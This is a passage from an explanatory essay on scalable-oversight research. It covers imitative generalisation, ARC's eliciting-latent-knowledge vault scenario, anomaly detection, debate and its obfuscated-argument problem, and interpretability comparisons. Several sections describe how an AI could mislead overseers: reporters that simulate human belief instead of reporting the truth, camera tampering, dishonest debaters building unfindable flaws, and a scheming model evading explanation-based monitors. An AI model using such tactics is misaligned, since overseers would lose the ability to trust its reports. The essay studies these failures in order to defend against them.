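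The choice is harder if the snow predicts the labels slightly better than the dog's appearance does, perhaps because some of the dogs are partly hidden. In this invented example, people give a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the text "a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf", and 1 in a billion to "a husky is any dog on snow". They give each photograph's correct label a probability of 0.95 using the first text and 0.96 using the second. A third text combines the two: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf, and whoever took these photographs found them all on snow". The scores use natural logarithms, so the best text has the score closest to zero.

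| Text | Prior | Probability of each correct label | Score with 1,000 photographs | Score with 2,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog like a wolf | 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 | −58.2 | −109.5 |
| Any dog on snow | 1 in a billion | 0.96 | −61.5 | −102.4 |
| Dog like a wolf, found on snow | 1 in 100,000 | 0.97 | −42.0 | −72.4 |

If the search considers only the first two texts, the description of the dog wins with 1,000 photographs because of people's prior. Its lead is 3.3, which makes it about 28 times as probable as the snow rule. With 2,000 photographs the snow rule wins, because the prior counts only once and each photograph adds a little more evidence for the snow rule. So a good prior isn't enough to keep out a misleading cue that fits even slightly better than the real feature.

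The third text wins in both cases. People who accept it know that the snow was a peculiarity of the first set, so they can still recognise a husky on grass. The method therefore needs a search good enough to find texts that account for both the misleading cue and the real feature.

A question tree can replace the individual people. Then z could be a whole library, and the tree would look up the passages relevant to each question. Without a text that records the lessons of the data, the tree might have to go through the data again for each new question. For the best retinal network, that would mean looking through 1.8 million photographs, which would take 30,000 hours at one minute each.

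Christiano was much more hopeful than he had been a month before. He now saw no candidate for a fundamental obstacle to amplification and debate, though he said the new approach might still fail for deep philosophical reasons.

### Texts too long, too subtle or too expensive

In the original proposal, z might run to trillions of words, more than anyone could write down, so another model would produce whichever part the tree asked for. Christiano later moved away from this version, partly because of work on long arguments that nobody can check. In a comment on his own post, he reasoned that a network's weights are already a summary of the data, so z only needs to be about as large as the weights. But if z also has to be competitive, he thought, it must "look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". He wondered whether he had only restated the original problem. For example, the retinal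 network's weights would be the right size, but nobody could learn about eyes by reading them.

Some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. Barnes points out that explaining how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than showing someone examples. Diagrams could help, since people are good at seeing, but it is less clear what would help people follow instructions about how proteins fold. She imagines a blind person who has to label photographs using only written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to detect edges by doing calculations on pixels, then build everything else on that.

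Barnes therefore suggests that z could be a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The blind person could run the network and reason from its detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats without knowing how they work. OpenAI had already built something similar called the Microscope, a collection of images showing what each important neuron in several vision networks responds to. According to Barnes, the team that made it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

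The notes can be wrong, though. If someone labels a snow detector "husky detector", people who rely on that label will do just as well on the first set of photographs. Barnes hopes that people would see from the network's structure that the detector responds to snow and ignores ears, tail and coat, and would therefore find the notes implausible. This requires them to understand the network well enough to spot the mismatch. The search may also favor notes that exploit flaws in people's judgment, because it rewards any text that people rate as plausible, and a persuasive falsehood can score as well as a truth if both lead to the same predictions on the old data.

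The final network can also fail in ways that are too rare to show up in training. A commenter on *Learning the prior* imagined a network that trains on N answers from people and then gives 10N answers. If it has a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time, there is about a 90% chance that none occurs during training, and about a 63% chance that at least one occurs afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method only ensures good quality on average and needs separate protection against rare failures, but said that without the method, developers wouldn't even know which answers were good.

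The search may take too much computation. Gradient descent adjusts numbers, and there is no equivalent calculation for changing a word. Christiano suggested having people propose texts and changes to them, training a model to imitate these proposals, and searching among the model's internal codes, which are numbers. He still thought that finding z might be much harder than training a network directly on the data, and to be competitive it should be nearly as easy. Developers have since tried a more direct search, using language models that rewrite their own instructions.

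He also accepted that people with a few pages of background would predict less well than someone who had spent years practising on the data. Delavari and colleagues' study of retinal photographs gives a rough idea of how large the loss can be. They weren't testing imitative generalisation, but the features they taught people in 15 minutes amount to a short z, and learning them closed less than a third of the gap between guessing and the best network. A text selected from thousands for how well it helped people predict might do better than one researchers put together by hand, but to match the network it would have to improve on guessing by more than three times as much.

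### The guarded diamond

In December 2021, ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* examined whether any of these methods would work in the worst case. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A search program checks many sequences with the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

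A video can look good because the diamond is safe, because a fake has replaced it, or because someone has tampered with the camera. People can't tell which from the video, and the action sequences are too complicated for them to follow. But if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, its calculations must somehow reflect the theft. ARC wants to train an additional part, the reporter, that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

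Developers can train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, but two very different reporters would answer all of these correctly. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and reports what is there. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when someone fools the camera so well that people don't notice, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

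ARC treats the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to propose a new method.

The builder might have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. Observers who check only numbers 7, 12 and 90 will think the diamond is safe, but the operator knows it isn't and can supply the correct label. A simulator of ordinary observers would get some answers wrong.

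The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter answers every question correctly in training. Later, the AI system may find an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person knows, and even an extremely thorough simulated observer will miss it.

### "Gradient descent is more efficient than science"

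The obvious remedy is to teach people about transistors. AI assistants, perhaps trained by amplification or debate, could do research and explain the results, so that people keep up with what the predictor has learned. ARC assumes that these assistants work as well as anyone could hope and report their findings honestly. Under that assumption, most of the earlier objections to the question tree, such as the loss of context when people split up a task, no longer apply.

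Even so, ARC argues, the tree may fall behind the predictor. The predictor gained its knowledge through gradient descent, which keeps any change to the weights that improves the predictions. The tree gains knowledge by "doing science", which for ARC covers reading, arguing and experimenting, and it keeps changes that people understand. There is no particular reason why the two processes should learn the same things with the same amount of computing. For some kinds of knowledge, training a network that has it may take far less computing than training assistants that can explain it.

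ARC gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A more powerful version might cost much less to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. Similarly, biologists might one day do best by training large networks on biological data, without understanding anything about the networks except that they predict well.

The counterexample arises if the developers can't spend much more than it cost to train the predictor. Within that budget, the assistants teach people as much as they can, and the people use all they have learned to label the training cases. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people answers every training question correctly. If the system later exploits something they still don't know, this reporter will report that the diamond is safe.

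Imitative generalisation was meant to close this gap by searching for the best model of the world that people could adopt, instead of waiting for them to discover it. ARC objects that the best model may not include diamonds or robbers. It may describe the vault in terms that people have never used, in which case someone who adopts it can predict the video but can't say whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano's bridging hypotheses were meant to solve this problem.

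ARC didn't think this settled the question. It compared people in this position to a civilisation that receives the program code of the simulation it lives in. The civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules from the inside. With the code, and a view of themselves walking around in the simulation, its people might need only a few years to work out how the code relates to everyday life. Once they found the right correspondence, it might be obvious that it was right, but ARC couldn't describe a procedure for recognising it in every case.

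Developers might instead make training favour the direct translator, for example by penalising complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor. But the simulator stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, and the translator may have to grow. As an invented example, suppose the simulator takes a billion numbers to describe and the translator takes one number for every thousand variables in the predictor. With a billion variables, the translator takes only a million numbers, so the penalty favours it. With 10^13 variables, it takes ten billion, and the penalty favours the simulator.

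Another rule would favour reporters that can answer from early steps in the predictor's calculation, before it reaches the video. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first makes the camera show the diamond permanently, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has calculated that the robber controls the camera, people's beliefs are settled, but whether the robber will take the diamond is not. A reporter that predicts people's beliefs can therefore answer earlier than one that reports what happens to the diamond. ARC found some penalties more promising than others, but none that worked in every case it could think of.

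### How likely is the worst case?

ARC calls the gap between gradient descent and science plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that it exists. ARC says in a footnote that someone might find a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, which would defeat the counterexample. Under the rules of the game, the builder has the burden of proof, since a breaker only has to describe a situation that nobody can rule out.

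The report defends this strict standard by arguing that a method that works for today's systems may fail soon after they become more capable than people, leaving little time to find another. It also acknowledges that large models may mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to identify. The counterexample is therefore a reason not to rely on the tree, but it is weak evidence about what networks learn.

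*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) objects that ARC has shown only that amplification and debate could be expensive. In the post's fictional yacht party, a man admits that he lost his diamond after buying the cheapest vault. He had mocked his friends for paying five times as much for one based on debate. The post argues that an owner who cares about the diamond would pay for a reporter that can keep up with the predictor. He could also use debate to train the system that chooses the actions, as well as the reporter. The post suggests that ARC may have been thinking of competition between AI developers, which would make cost a serious concern in reality but not in the story.

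The critic is right that the argument is about how many resources a tree needs. ARC doesn't show that there is anything a tree could never learn, given enough time. But a tree may need far more than five times the resources, and nobody knows how that amount grows as networks become larger. Using debate to choose actions would also limit the system to plans that people can follow. That could matter even to a diamond owner if the robbers use systems without this limit.

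One reviewer of Christiano's essay on inaccessible information thought it likely that safety inherently reduces performance. In that case, any method of accessing the information would either slow the system down or introduce a new weakness. ARC was more optimistic, and expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why the problem was hard.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

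Late in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* reuses the vault example but limits the goal to distinguishing predictions in which the diamond stays from those in which it only appears to stay.

Suppose a program can find an explanation of why the predictor's videos show a diamond in the training cases, where the diamond is on its stand and light from it reaches the camera. If the predictor later produces a video of a diamond because someone has hung a photograph in front of the lens, the old explanation doesn't account for that video, and the program can raise an alarm. The explanation is a mathematical object that may be as large and unfamiliar as the network, but nobody needs to read it because the program only has to check whether it still applies.

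This gives up some of the knowledge that the question tree was supposed to provide. People who hear the alarm learn that the predictor has reached a familiar result in an unfamiliar way, but not what has happened to the diamond. The cause could be harmless, such as a new lamp. An overseer with an alarm may be able to avoid disaster, but it still lacks most of what the network knows, so it does not dominate the network in Christiano's sense.

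The approach needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. 4o4 AI's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes ARC's method, surprise accounting, which adds how surprising the explanation is in itself to how surprising the network's behaviour remains given the explanation. The best explanation has the lowest total. These two quantities are essentially the prior and the fit to the data from imitative generalisation, but a formal rule replaces the judgments that people were supposed to make.

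ARC allows explanations that fall short of proof. A commenter on the original *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described the idea as a way to state which parts of a system one treats as noise, or as independent of each other. He found the questions productive but wanted much more experimental work on which assumptions hold in real networks.

An invented example shows why such assumptions can be useful. Suppose a model behaves disastrously only if a code it calculates from its input has one particular value out of 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. The model calculates the code with a hash function, which scrambles the input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the code. Developers who try a million random inputs have about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the disaster, so they will almost certainly estimate its probability as zero. A program that examines the model can treat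 the code as a random number and estimate the probability as 1 in 2^40, which reveals the danger without finding an input that causes it.

Since 2025, ARC has organised its research around this kind of comparison, according to 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*. ARC aims to examine a network's structure and estimate properties of its outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. For safety, the relevant property would be how often a separate detector classifies the outputs as catastrophic. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the current target as producing estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as those from sampling. It also gives an estimated one to ten people working on this full-time.

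This goal is more modest than recovering everything a network knows, and researchers can measure whether they have reached it. It also rests on an assumption much like the one behind Christiano's tree. Shallow Review lists Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* among the results. Roughly, Neyman conjectures that if a circuit has a property that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit, then the property has a reasonably short explanation that a computer can check. Christiano's plan required something similar for people, which is a stronger requirement because a computer can check explanations that no person would understand.

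In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center still described its work as theoretical research on how to produce "formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior". In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls this agenda an ambitious bet and plans to spend six months advancing it, with the aim of using the explanations to detect and correct misaligned behaviour.

Critics doubt that the explanations will cover the behaviour that matters. A program has too little computing power to explain everything a network does, so it will naturally focus on whatever contributes most to the network's performance. A participant in the discussion of Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* considers a scheming model, one that behaves well while secretly pursuing other aims. The scheming may contribute nothing to the model's performance in training, so the program would have to explain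 it anyway while ignoring countless other details that matter just as little to performance. The participant saw no way to do this. Someone who had since rejoined ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025, but couldn't say whether the critic would find them more comforting.

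## 2020 to 2026: True conclusions whose arguments cannot be checked

ARC wants explanations that a program can check without anyone reading them. Another way to learn what a model knows is to have it produce arguments for its conclusions. The people in the tree wouldn't need Ramanujan's intuition if they could check his argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that might work even for arguments too long for anyone to read.

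In a debate, two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive version, one debater splits its claim into smaller claims that together support it. The opponent disputes one of them as false, the first debater splits that one, and so on until a person can judge what is left. So the debate follows a single path down a question tree. In the tree of 11,111 people, a path contains only five people, and the other 11,106 don't have to answer their questions as long as the opponent always picks a branch with a mistake.

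Irving and colleagues showed that if two debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time can use their debate to settle any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, even if the computer would need exponential time. Real debaters have limited computing power, so they may not be able to find the mistake in an opponent's argument.

### One bad step in a thousand

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests with people as debaters and judges. The questions were physics problems, such as one about an iceberg and another about a ball on a string. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but would still find the physics hard.

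Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant. Under the new rules, the opponent could question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement. But the researchers had no fix for the obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

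Their recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic, where "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, using a new statement. After ten rounds there are 2^10 = 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

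Barnes and Christiano also give an example from number theory. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, and a quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and RSA-2048 itself. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false. But someone who could always identify a false one could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers.

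The dishonest debater can also insist that the honest debater's proof that the test is reliable has a wrong step, without saying which. The judge then faces two long arguments, each with an opponent who claims it has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think a judge would be fooled in this case. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof should be much easier than factoring the number, so the failure to find one is good evidence for the proof. They saw no such clear difference between the honest and dishonest arguments about physics.

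Suppose exactly one of 1,000 steps is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random finds the flaw 0.1% of the time. Checking ten steps raises this to 1%, and the judge has to check 500 to have a 50% chance.

Small doubts about each step can also undermine a long honest argument. If each of 1,000 independent steps is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge has to be about 99.99% sure of each step. In some of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano studied, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single step to favour the honest debater, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

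The 37% figure depends on the steps being independent. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, each step is still 99.9% likely to be right, but the argument is certainly wrong. If instead every step is right exactly when one shared assumption is true, and that assumption is 99.9% likely to be true, the whole argument is 99.9% likely to be right. The judge can't distinguish these cases by looking at the steps one at a time.

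### Knowing that an argument is wrong without knowing where

A debater's good reasons for rejecting a conclusion may not help them find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano explain that experts use concepts that laypeople lack, and often trust those concepts because of experience. In a comment, Barnes imagines a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. The feeling may be reliable, but it won't convince a judge or show which step in someone else's argument is wrong.

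The same difficulty would arise with the retinal network. A dishonest debater could argue from 1,000 statements about blood vessels and patches of colour that a photograph shows a man's eye. An opponent with the network's knowledge could be nearly certain that it shows a woman's eye and still not know which statement is false.

Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and generalising from data. Debate is designed for step-by-step reasoning. Barnes thought it probably doesn't work very well for knowledge generalised from data, and that imitative generalisation might cover that knowledge.

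Amplification has an equivalent problem. According to Barnes, it arises when someone splits a question into parts and the model can't answer some of them. The tree may then give a wrong answer, and people can't always tell that tree from one that gives a right answer without expanding all of it. HCH itself has unlimited people and can easily check 1,000 steps. The problem affects developers, who had hoped that a trained model could explore a few branches and show that the rest could be trusted. Barnes and Christiano called it a possible "quantitative limitation", meaning that it concerns how much work is needed.

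### Writing out the whole argument

One fix is to have the first debater write out every step of the argument in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that this can make debate efficient for the debaters as well as the judge. In the simplest version, the opponent then points to a supposed mistake, and a person checks only that step. If the argument has 1,000 steps, the opponent may have to read them all, but the person still checks only one.

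If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than T. The number of human judgments does not depend on the argument's length. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power, because every step is visible and the opponent can predict how a person would judge it.

People don't always agree, so a second version lets debaters state probabilities. Suppose a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and gives a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent challenges that estimate, human raters look at the study, and the first model wins if roughly three-quarters of them find a clear flaw.

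This version requires that when the probability of each human judgment shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with K². For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, K is about 1,000 when people are nearly certain of each step, so K² is a million. The method therefore saves no human judgments on the long, fragile arguments that caused the problem.

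More basically, a model that relies on intuition must still be able to write an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable systems may do computations for which no argument of manageable length exists. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that even if one exists, it may be far longer than the model's own reasoning. For example, if the argument a person could check needs n² steps where the model needs n, a model that reasons in a million steps would have to write down a trillion.

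The retinal network's arithmetic doesn't count as such an argument. A person could check any single step, but checking them all would prove only that the weights output "male" for this photograph. It would still be necessary to show that the weights are trustworthy, which nobody can derive step by step.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

The other main repair lets the opponent express doubt without locating the mistake. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call the first debater the prover and the second the estimator. A round works as follows:

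1. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for whether they are true.
3. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round, and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

The prover scores if it correctly predicts whether the estimator's earlier probability is higher or lower than the new ones. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities. Later rounds count for more, so an estimator that misreports a probability at the start loses more when the prover detects this than it gained by misreporting.

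Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can assign each part a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with the original claim being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's 90% is wrong by only ten percentage points. If the prover splits that part into ten and picks again, the chance of having picked the flaw falls to 1%, and after a third round it is 0.1%. The prover gains very little because it can't tell where the estimator's numbers are wrong.

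Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, there is an estimator against which lying gains the prover close to zero on average. An honest prover can secure a larger reward if it knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable. Training that reaches the right kind of equilibrium should therefore produce a prover that answers nearly all questions correctly.

Stability limits how much small doubts can add up. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we accept the majority's verdict. To overturn that verdict, a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the verdict has at most a 0.4% chance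 of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated.

For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,000. The same 0.1% chance of error in each step then allows a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong, as when the chain has a single hidden flaw that is equally likely to be in any step.

The prover loses if the only argument for a true conclusion is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. They consider it safe because an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover whose argument is fragile. But the method rejects some correct answers, like the overseer that refused to reward actions it couldn't understand.

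The computation the estimator needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few parts. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but developers can't run the procedure that constructs it, because that procedure needs the true answers at every step. They would have to hope that ordinary training finds a suitable estimator.

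The first version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the corrected version, which appeared in July 2026. The stability condition remains a serious restriction. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, already relied on a stability assumption.

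### The price of a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. The opponent first looks at the structure of the argument. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, the opponent can demonstrate this and win immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure, and the debate continues there.

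In the example with two-thirds of the studies, at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong if the prover is lying about the majority. But if the prover says that 50 out of 99 studies support a claim, one wrong study reverses the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50.

With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, one debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64. About 300 debates would expose it with 99% probability. If every split has 99 parts, checking the full tree would require judging 99³ = 970,299 claims. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average.

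Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human judgments must grow at least in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of levels, if the method can only ask for judgments, not look inside them. Splitting a long chain differently doesn't avoid this. If all 1,024 steps must hold and the prover repeatedly splits the chain in half, ρ is only 2, but there are ten levels, so ρ^d is still 1,024. Debate then offers no real saving over checking every step.

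The limit applies to an opponent that can learn about mistakes only by asking for judgments. Li and colleagues leave open whether an opponent that can solve the same problems as the prover could do better. A reliable sense of which branch was wrong would help such an opponent, even if it couldn't explain why. Barnes hopes for a method that can recognise when the debaters would notice a mistake, and trust long arguments only then.

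Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, meet a similar limit using only one model. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, so they have a judge question a single model and spot-check the human answers its calculation relies on. This works if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of those answers were wrong. They cite a proof that no efficient method of this kind can check every calculation, because some depend on every answer being right.

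### Does this settle the dispute?

In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes said she was impressed by the proof but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original question was how to tell honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and a method that rejects both doesn't answer it. Irving agreed with her overall assessment.

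Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that a claim has a stable argument whenever enough independent evidence supports it. They acknowledge that nobody knows how often people can find such evidence, or whether a judge can tell that the pieces are independent. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, proposed a test in which the debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X and argue over whether it uses theorem Y, while the judge can't see the proof. Since a dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Zhu doubted that people could put this sort of mathematical taste into words.

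Another commenter asked what happens if only the prover can tell where the flaw is. Irving said that the two must have similar abilities and that the estimator should have access to the prover's thoughts or context. He expects a much stronger or very different prover to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. So debate needs a second model with as much knowledge as the first and an incentive to disagree, because an overseer with less knowledge isn't enough.

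Researchers have only started to test these ideas. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game and described their work as a study of misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. Other results are more encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports better results on mathematics than training one model directly against the same kind of judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate helped once the judge was capable enough. Those tests use problems with known answers, so they provide little evidence about knowledge that nobody can check.

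Even a debate that always reaches the right verdict can leave the judge unaware of things the models know. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Suppose two models debate whether a treatment will shrink a tumour. The judge may correctly decide that it will, without ever hearing that it also damages the heart. Informed oversight requires the overseer to know about the heart damage too, so somebody would have to ask about side effects.

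### Which intuitions can an argument bring out?

Argument works well when an intuition leads to a result that people can check without having the intuition themselves, as with Ramanujan's house numbers. It can also convey an intuition that rests on many separate signs, if people can judge each sign and the conclusion doesn't depend on any single one. For example, a debater could argue from the retinal features that Delavari and colleagues identified, and miscounting one blood vessel wouldn't necessarily overturn the conclusion. But those features account for only part of the network's ability, and a debate can't recover the rest until someone names more features that a judge can see.

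When an intuition is supported only by its track record, debaters can argue about that record. Suppose a network picks the man's photograph in 970 of 1,000 labelled pairs, and a debater claims that it is right at least 90% of the time on these pairs. If the claim were false, at least 71 of the 970 recorded successes would be mistakes, so checking one at random would expose a mistake about one time in 14. This argument is fairly stable, with a ρ of about 14, but it works only where people can check past answers, and they don't learn from it what the network has detected.

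An estimator that suspects something is wrong can give low probabilities to the prover's claims, even if it has no argument against them. The prover then loses unless it can show that those probabilities are too low. This lets the tree avoid relying on a bad argument without knowing what is wrong with it, although the tree will also reject good arguments that are equally fragile.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should put learning at its centre. Existing theory generally assumes that a correct answer can be certified in some way, but much of what networks learn from data comes with no such certificate. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing any translated sentences. Millions of sentences may support its choice of a word, so no single sentence matters much and the evidence might be very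 stable. But a judge who doesn't know the language can't tell whether any of those sentences supports the translation, and the model may be unable to identify which ones it learned from. The debaters may never reach a claim that the judge can settle, no matter how they split the question.

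## 2020 to 2026: How much of a network's knowledge has been put into human terms

Debaters can show a judge only what somebody can describe. Researchers can test how much people can describe by writing down what a network has learned, building a system that uses only that description, and measuring how much worse it performs than the network. In the few such comparisons, the performance gap varies greatly by task.

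### A curve detector written by hand

InceptionV1 is a network that classifies photographs. Ten of its neurons (units that each calculate one number from the image) respond to curves, each most strongly to curves at a different angle. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of these neurons, uses them as a test case in a disagreement about whether networks consist of parts that track properties people can put into words.

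Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out how the network computes these ten numbers and then built a replacement by hand. The lowest layer detects edges, and the layers above combine them into lines and gentle curves. Each curve neuron has positive weights to the line neurons that run along the tangent at each point of its curve. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but most of it is the same pattern at different rotations, so there is about 50 times less to understand. One of the researchers set all the replacement's weights without looking at the originals.

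The researchers compared the two sets of neurons on artificial curves with many radii and angles, and the handmade ones responded in much the same way as the learned ones. But the handmade neurons didn't handle colours and textures as well, so they lack part of what makes the learned detectors work on real photographs.

Curves are also an easy case, since anyone might guess that a network for recognising objects would detect them. Even so, a perfect understanding of the ten curve neurons would miss some of the network's curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes a search with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first one's activity from a large collection of features, using only a few at a time. Some of the features matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at angles that no single neuron covered.

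### Stockfish's two evaluations

Chess allows a much harder test, because two versions of a program can play each other. Stockfish, a free program stronger than any human player, looks ahead through many continuations and scores each position it reaches. For years it calculated the score with a formula that experts had written using chess concepts such as king safety.

In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that could produce the score instead. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network was given only basic inputs and trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, which were made by searching a moderate number of moves ahead. The network thus learned to approximate the result of a search, as in AlphaGo. The formula and the network both work with the same search program, so a match between them mostly compares the chess knowledge in each.

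The network had raised Stockfish's Elo rating by around 100 points by the end of that month, according to *Stockfish NNUE*. The program's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, later put the formula about 250 points behind. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A deficit of 100 points gives 0.36, and 250 gives 0.19. The gap seems to have grown, though the earlier figure comes from a version that still used the formula when one side was far ahead.

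The comparison is somewhat unfair to the formula, because the developers stopped changing it when they introduced the network. But they kept it for five more releases in case it led to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied the formula's removal from Stockfish in 2023, reports that this never happened. The note describes the formula as "probably the best of its class", but by then it took up about a quarter of the program's code and hardly affected the program's strength.

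The 250-point figure is out of date, and the gap is probably wider now. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release to rely on neural networks alone, and Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17. Version 18's network also takes "Threat Inputs", so a concept that any chess player knows can still be useful to a network. The developers supply the concept, and training determines how much each threat counts.

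Explicit knowledge can still produce strong play. With the formula and a fast search, Stockfish was far better than any human long before it had a network. This is encouraging for the question tree, which is also meant to produce good answers by combining a huge number of simple judgments. But if every doubling of search time were worth 50 Elo points, the formula would need 2^5 = 32 times as long as the network to play equally well. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would doom his approach.

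Not everything in the formula was explicit, either. The experts chose the concepts, but they adjusted the numbers by playing test games and keeping the values that won. A chess player could explain why an exposed king is bad, but probably not why the penalty should be 31 points instead of 28.

### Naming a bird from a list of answers

Image classifiers can also be forced to use concepts that people have chosen. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to predict 112 yes-or-no attributes of a bird, such as whether its wings are black. A second stage used only these predictions to classify the bird as one of 200 species. When the researchers trained the two stages separately, the system named the right species about 76% of the time, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network. The attributes preserved most of the accuracy, but the system made about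 a third more mistakes.

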